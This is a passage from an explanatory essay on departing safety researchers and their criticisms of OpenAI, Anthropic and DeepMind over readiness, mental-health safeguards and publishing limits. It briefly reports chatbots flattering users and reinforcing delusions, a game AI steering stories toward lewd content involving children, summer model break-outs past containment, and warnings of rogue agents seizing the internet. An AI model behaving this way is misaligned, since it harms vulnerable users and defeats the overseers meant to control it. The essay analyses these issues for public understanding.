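OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have edited the passage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company called its earlier caution "disproportionate" and wrote that "we didn't release the model". On its site, OpenAI instead calls the caution "outsized", credits it with "safety lessons", and says the company "initially" didn't release GPT-2. By adding "initially", OpenAI acknowledges that a release followed, which was part of Brundage's point. Nolan quoted the milder wording on 7 March, so if Mowshowitz copied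 the original, OpenAI changed it within days.

Mowshowitz also defends OpenAI's 2019 decision to release GPT-2 in stages. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, but a company cannot recall a model after other people have downloaded it. Although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, nobody could be sure of that beforehand, so it made sense to learn from smaller steps first.

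Brundage was probably right about the history. Still, this is a mild case of the complaint, since OpenAI simplified its past in a way that suited its current policy but did not hide any facts, and anyone could look up its earlier account.

### Adler on mental health and erotica

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and could safely relax many of the chatbot's restrictions. He said OpenAI would let verified adults use it for erotica in December. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

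Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, replied in an essay in *The New York Times* that month. He had dealt with erotica at OpenAI before. In 2021 the company discovered that more than 30 percent of players' conversations in a text adventure game built on its technology were "explicitly lewd". Some involved children, and the AI had sometimes steered the story in that direction itself, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch.

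Adler wrote that he had "major questions" about whether OpenAI had fixed the mental health problems, and that if it had good reason to think it was ready for erotica, "it should show its work". He did not call Altman's statement false, and he could not have known what OpenAI's latest tests showed because he had left the year before. Altman had told earlier critics that OpenAI was not the world's moral police, but that did not answer Adler, who had no moral objection to adults reading erotica and was asking for evidence.

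OpenAI published evidence on 27 October, about two weeks after Altman's post. It had updated ChatGPT's main model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), so when Altman made the claim he may already have seen encouraging results that the public had not. The main figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired responses in real use, against GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Score on OpenAI's hard test, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
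|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, ChatGPT had about 800 million users at the time, so 0.15 percent of them is roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small changes in method could change the estimates considerably.

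This was much more than most companies had disclosed, and the figures support Altman's claim that the model had improved, but it is harder to tell from them how safe it had become. OpenAI gave the percentage fall in bad responses in real use but not the starting rate. A 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 40 bad responses in every 100 difficult conversations to 14, or from 2 to 0.7. OpenAI also defined what counted as a bad response, and the clinicians who graded the answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

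OpenAI chose the hard test's conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers. If it chose them partly by looking for cases where the earlier model failed, the comparison would make the new model look better than it was. In August, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 showed "meaningful improvements" in areas including mental health emergencies. Two months later, the earlier GPT-5 scored 27 percent on the psychosis and mania test. The test was far harder than ordinary use, but a reader of the August announcement would hardly have expected that result.

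This case is easier to check than most complaints about OpenAI because outsiders can test the models themselves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of those conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o and two older models from other companies did so in about 69 to 82 percent. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, though they would still help with creative writing about it when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

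Transluce released its transcripts and grading rules, so other researchers can look for mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it data and special access under agreements, and Transluce published the template for these. Its results are good evidence that the models improved over two years, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem by October 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots over long conversations, found that GPT-5 challenged users more than GPT-4o did but still averaged nearly one flattering or over-agreeable response per turn. It also found that tests of the same model a few months apart could give different results, so nobody can fully reconstruct what users experienced that October.

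Altman's assurance about erotica held up less well. OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Altman had been confident that the company could keep minors from using it, but its system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. Engineers also struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios, and outside advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. Investors saw little profit in the idea, so safety may not have been the deciding reason. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

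Adler was therefore right to doubt that OpenAI was ready. His demand for evidence also looks reasonable given what the company said later. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls it had introduced in September 2025. This described how families were using the controls, not whether they worked. In October 2026, a separate report found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

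OpenAI has become more open since Adler's essay. In October 2026, it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and published in September 2026. Other people can use the test to compare models, but only OpenAI can measure how often its own models fail in real conversations.

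### Cunningham and the economic research

Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research team and left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* takes this account from a *Wired* article that relied on unnamed sources. *Wired*'s four sources also said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that at least one other member of the team had left.

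OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not just publish research on "hard subjects", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

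Kwon's position is defensible, because a company whose products may put people out of work arguably has a duty to address the job losses as well as measure them. But if economists can publish bad news only when the company has a remedy ready, the worst news will come out last. The memo is compatible with either reading.

Cunningham objected to OpenAI's omissions, whereas Brundage and Adler disputed particular sentences the company had published. Every study a company publishes can be accurate and still leave a false impression if it withholds the unwelcome ones. OpenAI has not released the list an outsider would need to check for this, showing which projects the team started, what each one found, and who decided whether to publish the results.

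OpenAI has released more data. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on a programme called OpenAI Signals and charts how use of ChatGPT has grown and spread to new countries and languages. The company filed it under Global Affairs, its heading for policy and government matters. The data are useful to economists, but they cover individual subscriptions and free accounts, and growing use is good news for OpenAI. They can show little about whether workers are losing jobs or pay, the subject Cunningham's colleagues thought the company was avoiding.

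At OpenAI he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his staff page at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, where he now works. The company did publish some of his work, then, which counts a little against a simple story of censorship, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that was typical.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Other critics instead suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products. Nolan recalls that in 2019 some wondered whether OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt to make it seem more powerful. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, thought OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety philosophy also felt like "marketing." "It's a way to hype AGI," he told Nolan.

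The suspicion has a sensible argument behind it. A machine that could end civilisation could presumably also do a lot of profitable work, so warning about the danger may attract investors. Talk of a distant catastrophe can also draw attention away from harms to customers now. And a company that describes its technology as too dangerous for most people to handle implies that it should be one of the few allowed to handle it.

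Jacob Coxon anticipated this reaction when he left Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in his post, and he told Axios the next day that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had given up his Anthropic shares, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything he wrote in the post. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he could still profit if fear of AI raised the value of the whole industry. But he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote either.

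Coxon's sincerity does not quite settle the matter, because a sincere warning can still help a company's sales. Someone who spends years among colleagues who think they are building the most powerful technology in history may come to believe it too, without intending to sell anything, and executives can benefit from their employees' sincere fear. But showing that someone profits from a warning does not refute it.

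The marketing theory is weakest when a warning hurts the company. OpenAI got a good deal of attention by holding back GPT-2 when it had no chatbot to sell, but holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 delayed a product that customers would have paid for. The theory also does little to explain warnings about the harms that concerned Adler, since a reputation for worsening delusions makes a chatbot sound defective rather than powerful. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and The Next Web reported that the company had listed the lawsuits for investors among the main risks to its business.

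## The claim that no company is ready for far more capable AI

Three people who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026 thought nobody yet knew how to handle AI far more capable than today's, a problem that good management would not solve. By contrast, a better-run company could have avoided most of the faults that former employees found in OpenAI, such as breaking its promise of compute or leaving too little time for tests. Miles Brundage wrote in October 2024 that no company was ready for AGI. In January 2025, Steven Adler called the race to build it a gamble, and in September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

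### Brundage's answer in October 2024

Brundage's job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for far more capable AI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Altman was among those who commented on drafts of the post, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. In the remarks Meyer printed, an OpenAI spokesperson praised Brundage's plans for independent research and did not dispute his statement.

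Brundage distinguished between being ready now and being on track to be ready in time. If AGI were six years away and the missing safety work would take four, for example, a company would be unready but on track. He did not say whether OpenAI was on track, which he thought depended on how the company's safety culture developed, how regulation changed its incentives and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He considered recent appointments to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but he expected the remaining gaps to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

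He encouraged most people who could get a job at OpenAI to take it, so he evidently did not think it was wrong to work for an unready company. He left mainly to work on the world's readiness from outside, with more freedom to publish, rather than because OpenAI was unready. He had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps.

### What being ready would involve

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He disliked treating AGI as a single threshold, and his team was working on a scale of levels. On that view, a company might be ready for the next level but not the one after it.

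Companies have to do some of the work. They need alignment methods that still work when a model is more capable than the people reviewing it. They need security that can keep out a foreign government, since whoever steals a model can remove its safeguards. They also need monitoring that stops dangerous actions quickly, including during training and testing.

Brundage argued that governments also need to act, because companies will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves. Their private interests differ from society's, he wrote, and regulation can narrow the difference. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing a catastrophe. That left little time to create new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing government powers. He also wanted Congress to give more money to the US AI Safety Institute,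 which he hoped would help the government think clearly about AI policy, and to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips.

His idea of readiness also went beyond preventing disasters. He thought AI might make early retirement affordable for everyone within years if governments shared the gains fairly, but that neither politics nor culture had prepared for people not needing to work. A company could solve alignment completely without addressing that problem.

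### Adler and the effect of racing

Adler had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety research for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the thread he posted on 27 January 2025, in which he called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," and argued that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time.

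Brundage had left open whether companies would be ready in time, and Adler gave a reason to think they would not. If safety work takes four years and competition brings AGI forward from six years away to three, a company that was on track will no longer finish in time, even if it is as careful as before. Adler described "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a lab that wants to behave responsibly has to worry about others cutting corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up.

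The same day, Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which appeared to have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. This shows how quickly a rival can change a company's timetable, although releasing a finished product sooner is not the same as building AGI sooner.

The weak point in Adler's argument is the assumption that safety work takes a fixed amount of time. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to use AI to do alignment research. If that works, more capable models would shorten the safety work as well as the wait for AGI. But a company would then rely on a system's help with alignment before it could reliably tell whether that system was aligned.

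Adler did not accuse OpenAI of acting in bad faith. He said he would miss many parts of his time there, and he asked the labs to be candid about what safety regulation they needed. He also said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and wondered whether humanity would still exist by the time he retired. His fear shows how seriously he took the danger, but it is not separate evidence for it.

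### Coxon's argument

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, as Huamani reported for the Associated Press. His work on pretraining made him a good judge of how fast models were improving, but he probably knew less about the safety teams' methods than Brundage or Adler did. In his thread, Coxon argued roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources, and progress is not slowing down.
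2. The people building them believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many senior people choose milder words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".
3. They keep building anyway. At OpenAI, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understand the stakes, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first.
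4. Trying to solve alignment in a hurry, in the middle of a race, would take extraordinary confidence that no better course is available.
5. A private company should not take that gamble on everyone's behalf.
6. A better course may be available, since American labs now seem more likely to agree on a slower pace, though preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

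He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He urged them to call for different conditions but did not tell them to resign.

In his first post, "self-improving" AI means AI that can automatically increase its own abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) notes that no lab had announced a working version by then, though OpenAI and Anthropic were already using AI to automate parts of model development. Such a system would make a lack of readiness more dangerous, because each version could build the next before people finish testing it.

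Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), but he did not say it was fake. His argument requires a substantial risk of extinction and a safer alternative, but extinction does not have to be likely. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could still accept the rest of his argument.

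Coxon's distinction between the two companies matters because it implies different remedies. OpenAI employees who have not taken in the stakes might act differently once they do. Anthropic employees already know the stakes, and would need some assurance that their rivals would stop too. Coxon wrote "many" about OpenAI's staff, a qualification that Nolan dropped. Days earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had publicly said AI was entering a frightening phase. This does not contradict Coxon, since leaders can be worried while much of their staff is not, but his description fits some people at OpenAI better than others.

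Critics questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had been there four months, which is still short. On tenure alone, his view of OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years, should carry more weight. But people with much more experience of Anthropic soon supported what he had written about its staff.

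Adler's language was harsher than Brundage's, and Coxon's was harsher still. The three had different jobs, and temperament may explain some of the change. Events also explain some of it, because Coxon could point to the summer's attack on Hugging Face, while Adler had no such incident to cite. The public debate had not escalated in the same way. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same as Coxon.

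### Replies from Anthropic's own researchers

Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, replied that "Jacob is correct here" about what Anthropic's staff believed. He also wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve that problem, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

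Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's plan got less attention than his extinction estimate, but it is much better evidence about readiness. His job requires him to know whether the company has a plan, while the estimate is a judgment about the future. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had little commercial reason to admit that it lacked a plan. He said the company was not clearly on track, which answered the question Brundage had left open, at least for Anthropic.

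Hubinger confirmed what Coxon had said about his colleagues' beliefs but did not endorse the whole thread. He said he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Their deadlines also differed. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. VandeHei and Allen obscured this difference by describing all the researchers as warning about "this decade".

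Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but gave no figures for this. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

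Coxon had attributed Anthropic's continued work entirely to its fear that others would be less responsible. Marks gave that reason too, but also cited commercial pressure, a less flattering motive. These motives are hard to separate in practice, because a company that believes it must stay ahead for safety's sake also has a reason to earn as much as it can.

### Anthropic's response

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, paddo reports. Shortly before the resignation, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

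The statement to CBS compares Anthropic with other companies today. Coxon was worried about systems that nobody had built yet, for which even the industry's best safeguards could be too weak. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded much more. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN on 13 September. The day before, he had published an essay calling for slower AI development and warning that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

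*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and that Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Paddo says Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh if the evaluators get this access, because outsiders could then learn how prepared a company is without relying on its own account. But paddo is right that Anthropic would still decide its own pace, and Coxon's objection was that private companies were making such decisions by themselves.

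### Present models and future ones

A company can handle today's models well and still be unready for superintelligence. Coxon conceded to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that does not undercut his argument, which was about future systems.

Executives at both companies have gone further and argued that capability and safety need not conflict. They told reporters that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be more severe when a model does stray. If a new model strayed a tenth as often as the old one but did 100 times as much damage each time, the expected damage would be ten times higher, even though the model would look better behaved in almost every test.

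A company that cannot contain its current models is unlikely to contain much stronger ones, so the summer's break-outs count against both OpenAI and Anthropic. A clean record would count for less in their favour, because a model may simply be too weak to get past its limits. Its good behaviour would then give little idea of what a stronger model would do.

### Doubts about the extinction estimates

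*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop. On 14 September, President Trump called the premise behind Amodei's proposal a "sick conspiracy". Neither phrase is a reason to think the risk is low.

A better objection is that nobody can check the numbers. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Paddo, who largely sided with Coxon, described Hubinger's 10 percent as a belief rather than a measurement. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, so such a figure mostly reflects how worried its author is.

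These estimates can be unreliable. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the answers evidently depended on the wording of the question. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but the figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. The two figures are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them combined.

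Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment, where they read the same papers and hear the same arguments. Hubinger and Marks are good sources on what Anthropic's staff believe, but their views on the danger are not independent.

VandeHei and Allen still thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. That early access has probably become more valuable. In 2024 Brundage wrote that there was no large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use, but by September 2026 OpenAI was training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public one. But an employee who sees a stronger model learns more about how fast AI is improving than about whether it will kill anyone.

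A sceptic who rejects the 10 percent figure entirely still has to answer Hubinger's admission about the missing plan. The most useful answer would address how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it is several decades away, a company can reasonably lack a plan for now, just as it can be unready in Brundage's sense and still be on track. But if it is only a few years away, even a small chance of disaster makes the lack of a plan serious.

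### What a readiness standard would measure

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing risk as models improve. The Rundown's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know what evidence would justify making models more capable, what findings would make the company slow down, and who checks those judgments. A company should also set the pass mark before it sees the results, because it will be tempted to lower it for a model that is nearly finished.

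A workable standard would apply to the next level of capability, as Brundage's scale implies, because nobody can test for a distant system whose abilities are unknown. It could include measures like these:

| Area | What to measure | A result that would mean "not ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | How often auditors find faults that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model | They find fewer as models become more capable |
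| Security | Whether hired attackers can copy a model | They succeed, or nobody notices the attempt |
| Monitoring | The time between a dangerous action and a shutdown | The model could do serious damage in that time |
| Law | Whether a regulator can see the results and stop a project | The company alone decides whether to continue |
| Public institutions | Whether a government agency can repeat the company's tests | It has to rely on the company's summary |

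Brundage compared the problem of checking the results to arms control. Countries find it hard to prove they are obeying a treaty without revealing military secrets, and an AI company would have to prove its model is safe without revealing how it works. Until companies can do that, he argued, each will suspect the others of neglecting safety and feel more pressure to do the same. Evaluators with the same access as employees could help, provided they are free to report what they find.

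Security and monitoring mostly require money and competent management, and a determined company could probably meet a high standard in both. But alignment may need a discovery that nobody has made. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about Anthropic. If the problems are hard but within reach of its current methods, he thinks it can fix its operational faults and succeed. If they go well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. In that case, a company could pass every other test in the table and still not be ready.

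## Leaving in order to speak and publish freely

Some researchers leave AI companies because they want to speak and publish without company review. Any company with competitors and lawyers will want to review what its staff write before publication, so a researcher can leave for this reason without thinking that the company's leaders are dishonest or its tests too hasty. Geoffrey Hinton gave this reason when he left Google in 2023, and he praised the company. Miles Brundage gave it when he left OpenAI in 2024, along with some mild criticism. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2025, also gave it, and he was openly unhappy with the company's leaders.

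### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton worked at Google half-time for ten years after it bought his company in 2013. On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* reported that he had left. He told the newspaper that Google had been a "proper steward" of AI (Fortune, 2023), but he thought the article implied that he had left to criticise the company. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that "Google has acted very responsibly" (Republic World, 2023).

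Some early coverage misread Hinton's reason for leaving, even while quoting his tweet. Startup Daily reported that he was leaving so that he could speak "without Google's executives breathing down his neck", then quoted the tweet, which mentions no pressure from executives. Republic World linked his decision to an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

Hinton described a restraint he placed on himself. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. A famous employee whose warning might alarm customers or regulators has reason to soften it, even if nobody asks him to. Hinton also had good things to say about Google, and he thought they would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore".

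His later accounts vary. He said in an interview for the University of Edinburgh that he left "because I was old" but used his departure to warn people, especially about the threat to human survival, which many were dismissing as science fiction. In June 2025 he told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that he left so that he could "talk freely at a conference" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He probably meant EmTech Digital, where, according to MIT Sloan, he spoke two days after the *Times* article appeared.

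These accounts fit together if Hinton was close to retiring anyway and chose a moment that suited the talk. In that case, his wish to speak freely explains when he left better than why he left. He also gave up much less than a researcher with 30 years of work ahead would have.

### Brundage on review and bias

Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing rules, and he thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. "For me the constraints have become too much," he wrote. Meyer summarised this as OpenAI increasingly restricting what Brundage could say. Brundage's own wording suggests a more mundane problem, that the review process took too much effort to get through, and he gave no example of a paper that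 OpenAI had blocked.

He also wanted to be "less biased". He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. Leaving deals with the financial interest faster than the partiality, since friendships and habits of thought continue after a job ends. He also expected leaving to make his warnings more credible, because people often dismiss talk of rapid AI progress as hype when it comes from the industry. Hinton had similarly said that his praise of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

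Brundage's remaining reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He said his three reasons were hard to rank.

### How review shapes research without a ban

An employer can change what its researchers publish without rejecting a paper. Lawyers may ask for softer wording, and managers may want to delay a paper until a product is out. Researchers learn which subjects cause these problems, and those who need publications for their careers start to choose easier ones, leaving no record of the papers they decided not to write.

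Delay alone can mislead readers. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies of its products in a year, and ten find serious flaws. If reviewers approve all the favourable studies but delay half of the others, the public sees ten good results and five bad ones. Readers would conclude that a third of the studies found flaws, when half did.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and set a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

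The company had a reasonable motive for secrecy, since its competitors could read its papers for free. But that motive is much weaker for a safety flaw than for a clever training method, because other companies' models may share the flaw, and their users are better off if those companies learn about it.

### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini studies how attackers can defeat AI models, so his job was to find weaknesses that a company might prefer to keep quiet. He announced his move in March 2025, a month before the *Financial Times* report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years because DeepMind's leaders disagreed with him about publishing. He believed research on security flaws should be open by default, and scientific papers should be free of publicity and of "the linguistic hedging of a legal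 brief".

To outsiders he seemed to be publishing normally, but he said he had managed it only through a "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A more junior researcher might not have dared, so the number of papers a lab publishes is a poor measure of how restrictive it is.

Carlini had shared his detailed complaints with colleagues but saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing them. Readers therefore know he had a dispute with DeepMind's leaders but cannot judge who was right. He excluded his immediate managers from his criticism, saying they had supported him in every way possible.

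He could have left the industry to start a security nonprofit, which interested several potential funders, and he briefly considered a university post. He chose a year at Anthropic because he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release, and because he thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people. He could also leave Anthropic after two months without wasting a donor's money.

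Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic before he accepted a job there. He concluded that the company kept its product work secret but published its safety research because it believed safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted he had received assurances that other recruits might not get, and he wrote, "Never trust a company completely." He was still at Anthropic in 2026, when the blogger Simon Willison mentioned reports that Carlini and two of the company's safety leaders were meeting officials at the US Commerce Department.

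Limits on publishing are at most part of the explanation for DeepMind's wider loss of staff. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the fall coincided with the tighter publication rules, but current and former staff also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also have secrets to protect.

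### What a researcher gives up

Brundage accepted that he would lose access to some information about the most advanced models. He thought enough information was public to justify urgent action. That was easier to believe in 2024, before the labs began holding back much stronger models.

OpenAI offered Brundage money for his new work, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his publications. He had not decided whether to accept, and worried that the support could compromise his independence or make it look compromised. A researcher who relies on a company for early access may soften criticism to keep it, much as Hinton felt obliged to be careful about what he said while at Google.

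Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, before Coxon's resignation, to join METR, an independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) complained that the frontier was "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose how fast their models were improving, and let independent assessors check whether they met minimum safety standards.

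If Benton is right, a researcher who leaves to inform the public will soon have little new to tell it. Joining an evaluator with inside access is a partial solution. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR could publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redactions left readers without much of the evidence they needed to check METR's conclusion.

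Independent groups also have far less money. Rishub Jain, a former Google researcher, co-founded the nonprofit Sampura Research, which wants people to stay central to supervising AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes the project as a challenge to companies that use AI to oversee AI. Jain and his co-founder had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. That can pay for a small team for some years, but it is far too little to train a frontier model.

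How much the loss of access matters depends on the work. Brundage thought that working outside a company was more often the better choice for policy research than for safety or security research. Researchers can compare laws or forecast job losses largely with public information, but they need access to an unreleased model to look for its faults.

### The case for staying

Some people concerned about safety have instead joined AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that after nearly seven years at a foundation that studies and funds work on AI risk, he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Outsiders can criticise that work, but only someone inside the company can do it. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

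Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued about whether people inside a company can trust their own judgment. One recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something is "probably more epistemically compromising than the equity". This concern resembles Brundage's worry about bias, and it applies equally to people who stay for good reasons.

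Some evidence suggests that employees who stay can change a company's policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

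OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so the employees may be claiming too much credit. That week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent was limited.

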